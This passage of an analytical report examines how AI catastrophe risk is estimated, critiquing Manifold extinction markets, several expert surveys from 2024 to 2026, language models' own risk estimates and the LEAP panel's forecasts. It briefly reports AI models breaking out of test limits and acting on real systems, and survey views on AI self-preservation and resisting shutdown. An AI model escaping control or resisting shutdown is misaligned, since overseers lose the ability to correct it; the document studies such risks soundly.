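The "no" share is worth more than 90 mana. Buying it for *q* mana brings 100 mana with a probability of 0.9, the chance of survival, but keeping the *q* mana also benefits the trader only with that probability. The trader therefore compares 0.9 × 100 with 0.9 × *q* and, because the 0.9 cancels out, should pay anything up to 100. Someone who believed in a 50% risk would reach the same answer, so if everyone traded this way, the price of "yes" would fall to zero however large they thought the risk was.

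The probability hasn't fallen to zero, partly because "no" shares take so long to pay out. For someone who can earn 5% a year elsewhere, 100 mana in 2100 is worth less than 3 today, so paying 86 for it makes no sense even for a trader who is certain that humanity will survive. The same thing happens on a smaller scale in election markets. According to Economist Writing Every Day's *Long-Run Prediction Markets Just Got More Accurate*, candidates with no chance in 2024, such as Hillary Clinton, could trade at 4 or 5 cents because betting against them paid so little.

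Some people also buy "yes", either to sell it later to someone more worried or to register an opinion. *Manifold Predicted the AI Extinction Statement*, by a Manifold writer, conceded that extinction markets are less reliable than others but described one of them as reasonably representative of users' beliefs. On this view, play money helps because people who can't get rich anyway may care more about being truthful than about profit. That is plausible for some traders, but the writer also worried about how many "yes" shares a single user held.

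*Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* says these markets "trade more like opinion polls", and a reader of Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* called them "mana-weighted polls". The second description seems right, and the weighting makes them worse than ordinary polls because one person can hold thousands of times as much mana as another.

### Loans and interest

In 2023 Manifold automatically gave traders interest-free loans of mana against their bets. Defenders of the extinction markets thought this reduced the distortion, because anyone sure that the world would end before 2030 could borrow and expect never to repay.

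The idea is sound because the worried side gets paid before the disaster, so belief affects the price again. Suppose the trader with a 10% estimate receives a sum now and owes 100 mana in 2030 only if the world survives. The expected repayment is 90 mana, so, ignoring interest, the trader should accept any sum above 90. Someone with a 50% estimate should accept anything above 50. On Manifold, though, being paid early isn't worth much because there is little to do with borrowed mana except place more bets.

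Loans also help people who bet on "no", but only partly. *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* points out that a bet always costs more than the loan it brings, and that traders pay for the bet before they receive the loan. It argues that interest payments are better because they compensate traders for the delay itself. Manifold later adopted both. As of January 2026, its *New financial system* paid 5% annual interest on positions and charged 0.03% a day on loans, or about 11% a year. It capped loans on any single market at 5% of a user's net worth and left older interest-free loans in place.

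Interest compensates Manifold traders for waiting for a question to resolve, but it may make prices on extinction questions less accurate. A sceptic can now hold "no" for decades without losing out, while nobody would be alive to collect on a correct "yes". Making long-term bets more attractive should therefore push the price of extinction closer to zero.

### Prices since 2023

The best-known of these markets belongs to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who thinks extinction from AI is highly likely. Traders bet on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2030, but Yudkowsky plans to cancel the market in 2027 and return their mana. Until then, they can buy "yes" and sell at a profit if the price rises. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* notes that this turns the market into a bet on how the estimate will change. Traders don't need to survive extinction to profit, but nothing ties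 the price to the real risk, because they buy based on what they expect other traders to pay later. The last ones to buy before 2027 will only get a refund.

The table gives the probabilities implied by Manifold prices. The September 2023 figure comes from Metastable's *Manifold Creator* page, and the June 2026 figure from James Dillard's *Manifold Creator* page.

| Date | AI wipes out humanity | Price | Traders |
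|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | Before 2030 | About 25% | – |
| 27 September 2023 | Before 2030 (Yudkowsky's market) | 21% | – |
| Early 2025 | Before 2030 (Yudkowsky's market) | 13% | – |
| Early 2025 | Before 2030 (Martin Randall's market) | 5% | – |
| Early 2025 | Before 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 | 12–13% each | – |
| June 2026 | Before 2100 | 14% | 814 |

In early 2025, two markets on almost the same event differed by eight points. Randall's market has no early cancellation, so its traders had more reason to bet on "no", and people who share Yudkowsky's views may have been more likely to find his market. Market design or the mix of traders can evidently shift a price by as much as it changed between September 2023 and early 2025.

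Part of that fall can be explained by the shorter time left before 2030. If the yearly risk implied by the 21% had stayed the same, the price would have dropped to about 17% by early 2025. The remaining four points could reflect less worry or, just as easily, a few large holders selling. Anyone who was sure of survival but could earn 5% a year elsewhere would have had no reason to push the price below about 21% at that point, unless Manifold compensated them for waiting.

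The prices for later dates are hard to take literally. A 13% chance of extinction before 2030 and a 12% or 13% chance before 2150 would leave no risk between 2030 and 2150. Probably hardly anyone bothers to correct a price when the reward is a lifetime away. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* gives this explanation for questions about still later centuries. For 2060 to 2150, it suggests instead that forecasters see little danger, which seems a less likely explanation.

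Traders also leave contradictions in extinction markets that they would quickly remove in other markets. Extinction from any cause must be at least as likely as extinction from AI, yet the creator of Manifold's *Will humanity go extinct before 2030?* remarked that it was priced below Randall's market on AI alone. Normally a trader could make a safe profit by buying "yes" on the broader question and "no" on the narrower one. But nobody would be alive to collect on the "yes" shares, so the trader would do better to buy only the "no" shares.

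The price for 2100 rose from 12–13% in early 2025 to 14% in June 2026. Such a small rise would mean little even in a good market. Interest payments should have pushed the price down, so worry may have risen by more than a point or two, but the effect of interest is unknown and the mix of traders may also have changed. These prices can't show whether traders' estimates of the risk rose or fell.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described the public alarm of September 2026. Even a jump in market prices after that alarm would be hard to interpret, because frightened new traders could raise a price without any existing trader becoming more worried.

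### Real-money exchanges

Polymarket and Kalshi, two prominent real-money exchanges, do not appear to offer markets on AI killing everyone or a tenth of humanity. In early 2025, Manifold had a second currency that users could exchange for dollars, but its long-running extinction markets are priced in mana, its play money.

Polymarket and Kalshi have both had trouble with bets on death. In 2026 Polymarket opened a market on the detonation of a nuclear weapon and removed it within hours, after nearly $1 million in trades, as 404 Media's *Polymarket Pulls Bet on Nuclear Detonation in 2026* reports. Kalshi had a contract on whether Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, would leave office. After reports that he had been killed, many traders expected "yes" to pay in full. Kalshi instead settled at the last price before his death and then wrote its treatment of such cases into its rulebook, according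 to DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash*. Given this reluctance to pay out on a death, Kalshi is unlikely to list a contract on an AI catastrophe that would kill a billion people.

### Markets on smaller disasters

Scrooge McDuck tried to fix the problem by creating separate markets on whether AI will kill various numbers of people before 2029. Most traders would survive even a disaster that killed 100,000 people, so they could collect their winnings. Scrooge McDuck expects deaths from AI to follow a power law, as deaths in wars and pandemics roughly do, so that each tenfold increase in the death toll makes a disaster less likely by about the same factor. Prices in the markets on smaller tolls would then help estimate the probability of larger ones.

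Small AI accidents help predict a catastrophe only if the harm grows smoothly from one to the other. Some people who worry about AI expect a few accidents and then the death of everyone, in which case years of small losses would reveal little about the final one. A comment on Manifold's market *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* argues that most disasters of that size would kill everybody. The market therefore mainly covers the narrow case in which AI kills about 400 million people and Manifold still exists to resolve it. The market stood at 5% in March 2025, with seven traders.

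Few people have used these markets. In early 2025 the one on 100,000 deaths had 28 traders, and the others had fewer than 15 each. Prices implied a 56% chance of at least 10,000 deaths and a 55% chance of at least 1,000, which can't both be right because any outcome with at least 10,000 deaths also has at least 1,000. Prices in a separate market implied a 32% chance that AI would cause a million deaths or $100 billion in damage before 2030, but that market counted deliberate misuse, and financial damage alone would be enough for a "yes".

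Other markets cover possible warning signs. In one, traders bet on whether an AI system that escapes its operators' control will cause $100 million in damage by the end of 2026. Kendiukhov opened another on whether Yudkowsky will ever claim to be more than 50% sure that AI will kill everyone within the following year. Traders who bet correctly can collect their winnings in both markets, though the second measures only how alarmed Yudkowsky is.

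A more ingenious fix is to bet on how experts will judge the risk in hindsight. Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe* relies on its creator's promise to poll experts in 2100 on what risk of extinction or worse by 2075 people should have assumed in 2023. In September 2025, with 17 traders, the price implied an answer of 38%. People who bet on a high answer could collect if humanity survives, but not for 75 years, and one trader asked what would happen if the creator had died by then.

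### Betting on the next survey

Markets on surveys of researchers can resolve much sooner. Manifold's *What will be the average P(doom) of AI researchers in 2025?* stood at 19% in February 2026, with 59 traders. The 19% is a forecast of the average answer, not the chance of an event. The creator had put the existing level at 5–10%, so traders either expected a large increase or were thinking of means rather than medians. Numerical markets like this attract less interest. One user complained about the small payouts and suggested splitting the answers into ranges, so that the winner would take everything.

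Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024) has a simpler rule. It resolves "yes" if the median answer to AI Impacts' long-run question exceeds 5% in the next survey, and "no" if the median is exactly 5% again. In May 2026 the price was 69%, with 49 traders. The bet is only about what researchers will answer, so someone who thinks AI is harmless could sensibly buy "yes".

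Traders disagreed about which survey was "next". The creator opened the market in 2024 and mentioned only the 2016 and 2022 rounds, although the 2023 results, with their median of 5%, were already public. An automated trader bet on "no" at 80%, partly because the 2023 round might count. In late March 2026 the creator ruled that the 2024 round would count and extended the deadline. The automated trader also asked for confirmation that the separate question about loss of control, which had a median of 10%, would not count.

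Manifold had shown 64% earlier that month, with 29 traders. The ruling alone could explain the later rise to 69%. If traders had previously thought there was a one-in-ten chance that the 2023 survey would count, which would guarantee a "no", ruling that out would have raised the probability from 64% to about 71%.

Even 69% looks high, given that only 38% of respondents in 2023 gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 10% chance. Unless many others chose numbers between 5% and 10%, about one respondent in eight would have to give a higher answer for the median to pass 5%. Traders may have expected a change that large, or some may have known more than the public, since researchers had answered the 2024 survey long before.

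Inside knowledge has moved a Manifold price before. In May 2023 traders bid down the chance that a prominent new statement on AI risk would appear that month to 10%. People who had seen or signed the statement on extinction risk then bought "yes", and the price had reached 59% shortly before its release. Unlike people betting on extinction, they could expect to collect their winnings if they were right. AI Impacts has published the 2024 survey since the creator's ruling, so the market on the survey's median can now pay its winners too.

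## Smaller expert surveys, 2024 to 2026

Apart from AI Impacts' work, at least six smaller or less well-known surveys between 2024 and 2026 collected views on AI from researchers, governance specialists, leaders in AI safety and American national security staff. Each reports answers from a single period, so none can show by itself whether estimates of catastrophe risk rose or fell. They don't form a series either, because they covered different groups and different disasters, and several of their best-known results aren't probabilities.

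### The greatest worries of 4,000 researchers

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London asked AI researchers in more than 90 countries, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) contrast this with the prominence of such risks in the media and policy. They describe their survey, which had over 4,000 respondents, as probably the largest of AI researchers so far.

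Respondents answered in their own words, and the team sorted 3,718 of the answers by hand. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* gives the full breakdown. Malicious use came first (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came sixteenth (3.4%), and its share was about the same in universities and industry.

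The percentages for all the topics add up to about 137%, so the team must have put many answers under more than one heading. The 3.4% is the share of people whose answer mentioned existential risk, alone or with other topics. Adding two related headings, "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%), would bring the total to 8.4% at most. The team may also have put some people who fear an engineered pandemic under "malicious use". Even on a generous count, most researchers' answers were about other topics.

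The answer in Karanam's title, "Our survey suggests not", goes too far, because a person's greatest worry doesn't show how likely they think extinction is. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance this century, and is certain that AI is already spreading false information, could easily name false information as their greatest worry. The 2,778 researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment and ranked false information first among eleven concerns. The UCL result is about as consistent with a median of 5% as with a median of 0.5%. Karanam also says that the answers are valuable for what they reveal about researchers' perceptions, not for their predictive power.

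O'Donovan and colleagues deliberately asked an open question. They argue that surveys asking for the probability of a catastrophe, or the date of a technological threshold, hide the uncertainty and variety of scientists' opinions. The argument has some merit, because respondents asked for a number will usually give one even if they have never thought about the matter. An open question doesn't suggest extinction to respondents. But it measures how readily people think of a danger, and they may rarely think of one they consider fairly likely.

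The response rate was 4%, which implies that the team contacted roughly 100,000 people. The rate for AI Impacts in 2023 was 15%. A low rate skews the results only if the people who replied had different worries from those who didn't. For the true share naming existential risk to be 10%, researchers with that worry would have had to reply about a third as often as everyone else. This is possible, but there is no obvious reason for it, so the finding that few researchers put existential risk first is probably right.

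According to early results reported by Tech Brew (2025), four in ten of the survey's respondents said that AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% said that it should. Respondents who considered AGI inevitable were more likely to favour speed and to expect more benefits than risks. Repeating the questions with a similar sample could show whether researchers had become more preoccupied with existential risk or more cautious about speed, but not whether they thought a catastrophe more likely.

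### Two outlooks among 111 experts

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses (10%). Most of those invited had published at the NeurIPS conference. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from a Cambridge fellowship that Field also belonged to.

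Field's main results are ratings of agreement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), not estimates of "P(doom)", which is slang for a person's probability of an AI catastrophe. The table gives the share of all respondents who agreed with each statement, then the average rating in each professional group.

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
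| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
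| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

The safety researchers' answers stand out, but there were very few of them, probably seven, since all their averages are multiples of one seventh. The 77% in the first row isn't due to them alone, because academics and industry staff also agreed with that statement.

Field identifies two outlooks from the correlations between answers. People who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to think its risks are overstated, it will have no goals of its own, and its operators can switch it off. They also tend to want AGI sooner. People who see AI as an "uncontrollable agent" expect it to develop a drive for self-preservation and want researchers to take catastrophe seriously.

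The two outlooks are real tendencies, but calling them "camps" would overstate the division. Field counted two statements as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25, which means that one answer may account for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Correlations also show which beliefs go together, but not whether people divide into two groups with few in between. Many respondents were in between. Since 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought those risks were overstated, at least a fifth agreed with both. The two opinions are compatible, because someone can think a danger is exaggerated and still want specialists to work on it.

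Field's other main finding is that many experts did not know basic AI safety terms. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem. 58% had at most heard of "scalable oversight", which means ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. The share was 63% for "instrumental convergence", the idea that self-preservation and gaining resources would be useful to AI systems with very different goals.

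The abstract reports that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but the 63% figure implies that 37% knew at least a little about it. The 37% is probably safer to use because it comes from the detailed results. Some of the experts may have been unfamiliar with the term simply because they specialise in other areas, since 43% of the same group had little or no familiarity with empirical risk minimisation, a standard idea in machine learning theory.

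The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with the safety terms. Field infers that lack of exposure to the arguments contributes to scepticism, and recommends explaining the concepts better. But concern could just as well lead to familiarity, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Both explanations also fit AI Impacts' 2023 finding that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave a higher median risk estimate than the rest. The 2023 experiment with sceptical forecasters is some evidence against Field's explanation, since weeks of reading and discussion barely changed their estimates.

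### A Delphi panel with a lower bar for catastrophe

In late 2025, researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts judged that 18 of the 24 had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave an AI catastrophe by 2030 a 0.35% chance, but different definitions of catastrophe could explain nearly all of the difference.

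The Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, came out in June 2026. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, it defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. An event could meet this definition without killing anyone, since a severe hurricane can cost $100 billion and a bad enough cyberattack could too. The tournament's definition required the deaths of a tenth of humanity, about 800 times the Delphi study's death threshold.

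The team used the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings anonymously, see their peers' reasoning and then revise. All three rounds took place within a few months, so differences between them would show the effect of reading other people's arguments, as in the tournament, rather than a change of opinion over the years. The panel came from industry, academia, government and what University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) calls the community, so it was much broader than a sample of AI researchers.

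According to MIT Sloan's summary, the experts rated each risk under two scenarios. When they assumed that governments and companies would adopt cost-effective precautions, every estimate fell, but all 24 stayed above 5% and five stayed above 10%. Those five were dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. At least two, environmental harm and unemployment, could easily pass the financial threshold without resembling the disasters in the other surveys.

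The figures for the 18 risks can't be combined into one probability of catastrophe. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If they all described the same possible event, it would be 10%. The risks overlap heavily, since a cyberattack might involve dangerous capabilities and also centralise power, so the panel's implied probability is somewhere between 10% and 85%.

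The panel's priorities are easier to interpret. Asked to choose their top three risks, 26.8% of the experts included weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% the centralisation of power and 22.1% disinformation. No risk was chosen by as many as a third of the panel. IDM compares the study with the tournament experts' 3% for extinction from AI this century, but the 3% and the 10% refer to such different events that the gap between them doesn't show whether experts had become more worried.

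### Leaders in AI safety, February 2026

Attendees of the Summit on Existential Security gave the highest median probability of extinction or a comparable disaster in these surveys, as one would expect. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the summit, a small meeting for leaders in work on AI safety and other existential risks. In February 2026, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%.

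The question did not mention AI, though these figures are often taken as estimates of risk from AI. One respondent wrote that most of their probability came from the indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. AI was surely the main worry for most of the others, but the 25% is an upper limit on the risk that a person with the median view would attribute to AI.

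Respondents also understood disempowerment differently. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human values still had a major influence, even if no present-day humans were around. A third asked how much control most people have over their lives today. Two people who expected the same future could therefore have given very different probabilities.

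Even this select group disagreed widely. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, the middle half fell between 14% and 50%, and nine people answered 70% or more.

The organisers said their sample probably leaned towards people who already considered the risks serious. A critic argued that the guests came largely from one intellectual cluster, representing perhaps 30% of the thinking in the field, and had received widely read memos promoting particular views before the survey. An organiser conceded that the memos had some influence but thought many guests had formed their opinions earlier or had answered before reading them. Another critic asked whether the strongest opponents of the consensus had been invited, from campaigners for a pause to academic specialists in machine learning. Including more pause campaigners would presumably have raised the median, so the selection did not necessarily inflate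 it relative to the whole AI safety field, though it almost certainly did relative to AI researchers in general.

The same people gave a median date of 2033 for AGI, defined as AI able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Those who gave earlier dates tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was only −0.25. In a sample of 59, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, about one time in eighteen. Even if the link is real, someone's AGI date is a very weak predictor of their risk estimate.

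The 25% does not necessarily show a rise from the 20% that the "concerned" group gave in the spring of 2023, because the earlier question was narrower. It covered only AI and excluded any disempowerment that people survived in reasonable numbers. A wider question should get a higher answer even from people whose views have not changed.

### US national security practitioners, spring and summer 2026

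The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 people with experience in fields such as intelligence, cybersecurity, military planning and nuclear policy (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, *AI and the Future of National Security*, 2026). Forecasting projects have mostly missed this group. About 87% of the respondents were serving or had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. They answered more than 70 questions between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Two of the report's four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute.

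The sample is less typical of national security staff than its description may suggest. The institute looked for people with significant experience, and more than 93% of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy in some form. The Future of Life Institute, which paid for the survey, has campaigned for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely, which may have affected who wanted to take part.

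The median respondent gave a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. Only one respondent in four gave a probability of 10% or more to an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050, so the median was below 10%. Someone who held both median views would therefore think that a loss of control would lead to a global catastrophe less than a third of the time.

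Answers on loss of control may have varied widely because the wording covers both an AI agent that briefly escapes a test environment and an AI that nobody can ever shut down. In July and August 2026, several companies and a British government body disclosed incidents of the milder kind, in which AI models broke through their limits and acted against real systems. OpenAI published the first of these disclosures on 21 July, six days after the survey closed. If the question were asked again, answers could easily be higher just because respondents had recent examples in mind.

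Tkeshelashvili and colleagues emphasize a comparison between the catastrophe risk people expected and the risk they would accept. Of those who answered both questions, 61% put the risk "at or above" the level they considered acceptable. At one point they write that most respondents believe the risk already exceeds their limit. This does not follow, because the 61% includes anyone who gave the same number for both questions, such as a person who expected a 1% risk and would accept 1%.

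Loss of control was not the respondents' main worry. When they chose the top threats to national security, 72% included misuse of AI by adversaries, 51% automated disinformation and 39% the gradual surrender of decisions to AI systems. Most respondents (63%) expected AGI-like systems by 2032. The institute calls its project the AI Risk Barometer, but a single survey can't show whether opinions are changing.

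### Support for slowing down, November 2026

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 7 November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. This result shows which policy respondents preferred, not how likely they thought a catastrophe was. A researcher who puts the risk at 1% might want to slow down because the benefits can wait, and one who puts it at 20% might oppose slowing down because a less careful rival would take the lead. Worries about jobs or cyberattacks could also lead someone to favour a slower pace.

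In the 2024 UCL survey, four in ten researchers objected to developing AI as quickly as possible. A larger share in the later survey wanted to slow or stop development, even though that is a stronger position. Researchers may well have become more cautious in the two years between the surveys, but the questions and samples differ. It's also possible to want restraint at the frontier while welcoming rapid progress in areas such as medical imaging.

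### The same question, put to 241 language models

Published survey results also reach the language models that people now consult about AI risk. On 6 November 2026, Kauk asked 241 models from 33 developers AI Impacts' general question about extinction or disempowerment. Kauk's *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares their answers with those of the 1,321 researchers who answered the question in 2023.

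| | Researchers, October 2023 | Language models, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 10% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 10.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 0% to 70% | 3.5% to 15.8% |
| Standard deviation | 23 points | 4.6 points |

Kauk asked each model the question five times at every reasoning level available and averaged the runs. More reasoning hardly changed the estimates, though it raised the upper end of the models' self-reported uncertainty ranges. At the default settings, 88% of answers listed loss of control over AI as the most likely cause.

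The models' median is twice the researchers', but this is not evidence that the risk has grown or that researchers underestimated it. Developers train language models on text that includes the surveys and the many articles about them. Kauk says that the models' answers probably echo this material, as well as choices developers made when training the models to behave acceptably. In 18% of the explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar authorities.

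The number 10% is also easy to find in coverage of AI risk. It was the researchers' median on the question about losing control, and 47% of those who answered the general question gave 10% or more. It lies between the median and the mean for the general question, about where a model might end up if it blended the published figures. The narrow spread of the models' answers also suggests that they are repeating published figures. Researchers who all repeated figures from the same few articles would agree about as closely as the models do, and surveying more of them would add hardly any information.

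The comparison has another weakness. Kauk copied the survey question word for word, but the message to the models then described four possible causes of disaster, with examples such as engineered pathogens and AI systems that deceive their operators. The researchers did not have such a list next to the question. Vivid examples can make an outcome seem more likely, and these may have raised the models' answers or pushed the models towards naming loss of control.

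Two patterns in the data are harder to explain as simple repetition. Models that cost more to use, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Kauk calls this only an association. Larger models may give higher estimates because they learned more of the literature on AI risk, in which case they would be repeating it more thoroughly. Newer models agreed with one another more closely than older ones did, but their estimates were no higher, even though they were trained on more recent text. Kauk suggests testing whether models still give an estimate of 10% when developers leave the published estimates out of the training data.

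## The expert panel's catastrophe forecasts of June 2026

Most of the surveys from 2024 to 2026 defined disaster in their own way, so they are hard to compare with forecasts made before ChatGPT. The ninth survey of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), conducted between 19 May and 10 June 2026, used the same threshold as the 2022 tournament, which was more than a tenth of humanity dying within a five-year period. The median expert gave a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe on that scale by 2100, compared with 12% for the median AI expert in the tournament.

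This difference is poor evidence that experts have become less worried, because different people gave the two sets of forecasts under very different conditions. The survey is more useful for learning how experts relate the speed of AI progress to its danger.

### Slow and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, asked members to forecast catastrophe under different assumptions about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030. It had already written three scenarios for the panel in 2025: slow, moderate and rapid progress. The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it. An ability counts only if an AI system is about as reliable as human professionals and costs no more than a suitable professional would earn in the same time.

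In Murphy and colleagues' slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It reviews research literature as well as a good PhD student, but rarely finds new solutions to hard problems. It can complete about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. It can book a week's family holiday and make a song as good as a major label's, but its novels need heavy rewriting. Robots in some homes can make coffee and load a dishwasher, slowly and with occasional help.

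The rapid scenario describes AI that matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. The examples in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* include prize-worthy novels, new cancer cures that AI develops independently, and years of research done in days or weeks. The moderate scenario falls between the slow and rapid scenarios.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median forecasts for an AI catastrophe in the slow and rapid scenarios:

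| AI catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100 but too low for 2030. The ratio is probably smaller for the later dates because the scenarios end in 2030. AI that is only an assistant in 2030 could still overtake people by 2045, so the 2% for the slow scenario includes the risk from powerful AI that arrives after 2030.

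In the forecasts for rapid progress, only a tenth of the century's risk falls before the end of 2030. That may be because AI could reach the required level just before that deadline, with little time left to do harm. But half of the risk falls after 2050, when AI would have matched or surpassed the best humans for at least twenty years. The median forecasts fit better with dangers that build up slowly, or with a long period in which something could go wrong at any time, than with AI seizing control soon after it surpasses human ability, as some people who worry about AI expect.

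Both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress is more dangerous because governments and society have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would reach the 10% threshold. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and prompt governments to impose protections.

Speed may not explain the whole difference between the two columns. A world in which AI advances rapidly may also be one in which governments regulate it weakly or companies race harder, and those conditions could be dangerous in themselves. The forecasts show how much riskier experts think a rapid-progress world would be. They may think that slowing AI down would reduce the risk by less than that.

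The institute's summary gives only the median answers to these questions, without the number of respondents or the spread, which could be large. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, a minority of very worried respondents pulled the mean answer on extinction or disempowerment to more than three times the median. A similar minority among LEAP's experts would not show up in its medians.

### AI's share of all catastrophes

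The panel also forecast the chance of a catastrophe of the same size from any cause. The median expert put that chance at 15% by 2100 if AI progress is rapid, compared with 10% for AI alone. The institute divided each expert's AI forecast by that expert's forecast for all causes. The median share was 67% under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress.

In *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute later published the experts' forecasts made without any assumption about progress. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 4.2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

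The experts seem to expect about the same risk from causes other than AI however fast AI advances. Subtracting the AI risk by 2100 from the total leaves five percentage points, both under rapid progress and with no assumption about the pace of progress. Under slow progress, the AI risk is 2% and makes up 30% of the total, which implies a total of about 6.7% and leaves about 4.7 points for other causes. All these differences are rough because they are calculated from separate medians.

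The reason for this isn't obvious. Rapid progress might reduce other dangers, for example through better vaccines, or increase them by making weapons easier to build. The two effects could cancel out, or forecasters may have counted the extra danger from weapons as AI risk. Experts who gave AI a large share of the risk wrote that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it. Those who gave it a smaller share thought the other main dangers were substantial on their own. Two people who expect the same engineered pandemic could therefore disagree about AI's share just because they classify the pandemic differently.

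Metaculus users' forecasts implied a risk of about 9% from AI by 2100, roughly a quarter of their total catastrophe risk of about 35%. The LEAP experts' median forecasts were 10% for all catastrophes and 5% for those caused by AI, or half the total. The two groups are therefore closer on AI than on catastrophes in general.

### A predicted vote is not a probability

Combining the slow and rapid forecasts into a single estimate requires the probability of each scenario. LEAP seemed to have provided these in 2025, when the institute reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress 28%, which left 49% for moderate progress.

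However, the institute had asked the experts what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for AI's general level. It hadn't asked how likely each scenario was. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal showed why the two answers can differ, even for someone who reasons perfectly.

Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The expert thinks that 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" if it happens, and that 20% will choose it if it doesn't, since people judge such things differently. The institute scores answers to this question by their squared error, so the best answer is the average share the expert expects:

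0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

The expert should therefore answer 36%, although the probability is 23%. The reverse calculation is more worrying for anyone who wants to use the published figure. If experts answered the question literally and shared those expectations about the panel, an answer of 23% would imply only a 4% chance of rapid progress:

(23 − 20) / (90 − 20) = 0.04

Many respondents probably did not answer the question literally. With the scenario descriptions, it ran to three and a half pages, and the institute did not restate at the end what it was asking for. One respondent, the superforecaster David Mathers, later admitted that he had misread it. There is no way to tell how many others made the same mistake and gave their own probability, but if most did, the 23% is a reasonable estimate of what they believed.

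The institute corrected the wording in its report and announcement. Both now state that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say that AI most closely matches the rapid scenario. The new wording describes the answers accurately, but it can't show what respondents meant by them.

The institute also defended asking the question this way. It said people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, which would make forecasts of the scenario itself hard to score, but the panel's votes can be counted. Ezra Karger added that even someone who will call progress rapid whatever happens can usefully predict what others will say. These are good reasons to include the question, but titotal is right that the institute should also have asked for people's own probabilities. Karger also said that each of the report's five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence, and titotal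 agreed that the error did not invalidate the rest of the report.

Yarrow Bouchard, the reader who first noticed the problem, also objected that even the slow scenario required too much progress, and put the chance of AI gaining the abilities it describes by the end of 2030 at well below one in a thousand. At the time, Metaculus users did not expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032, though their question set a stricter test than making coffee and loading a dishwasher.

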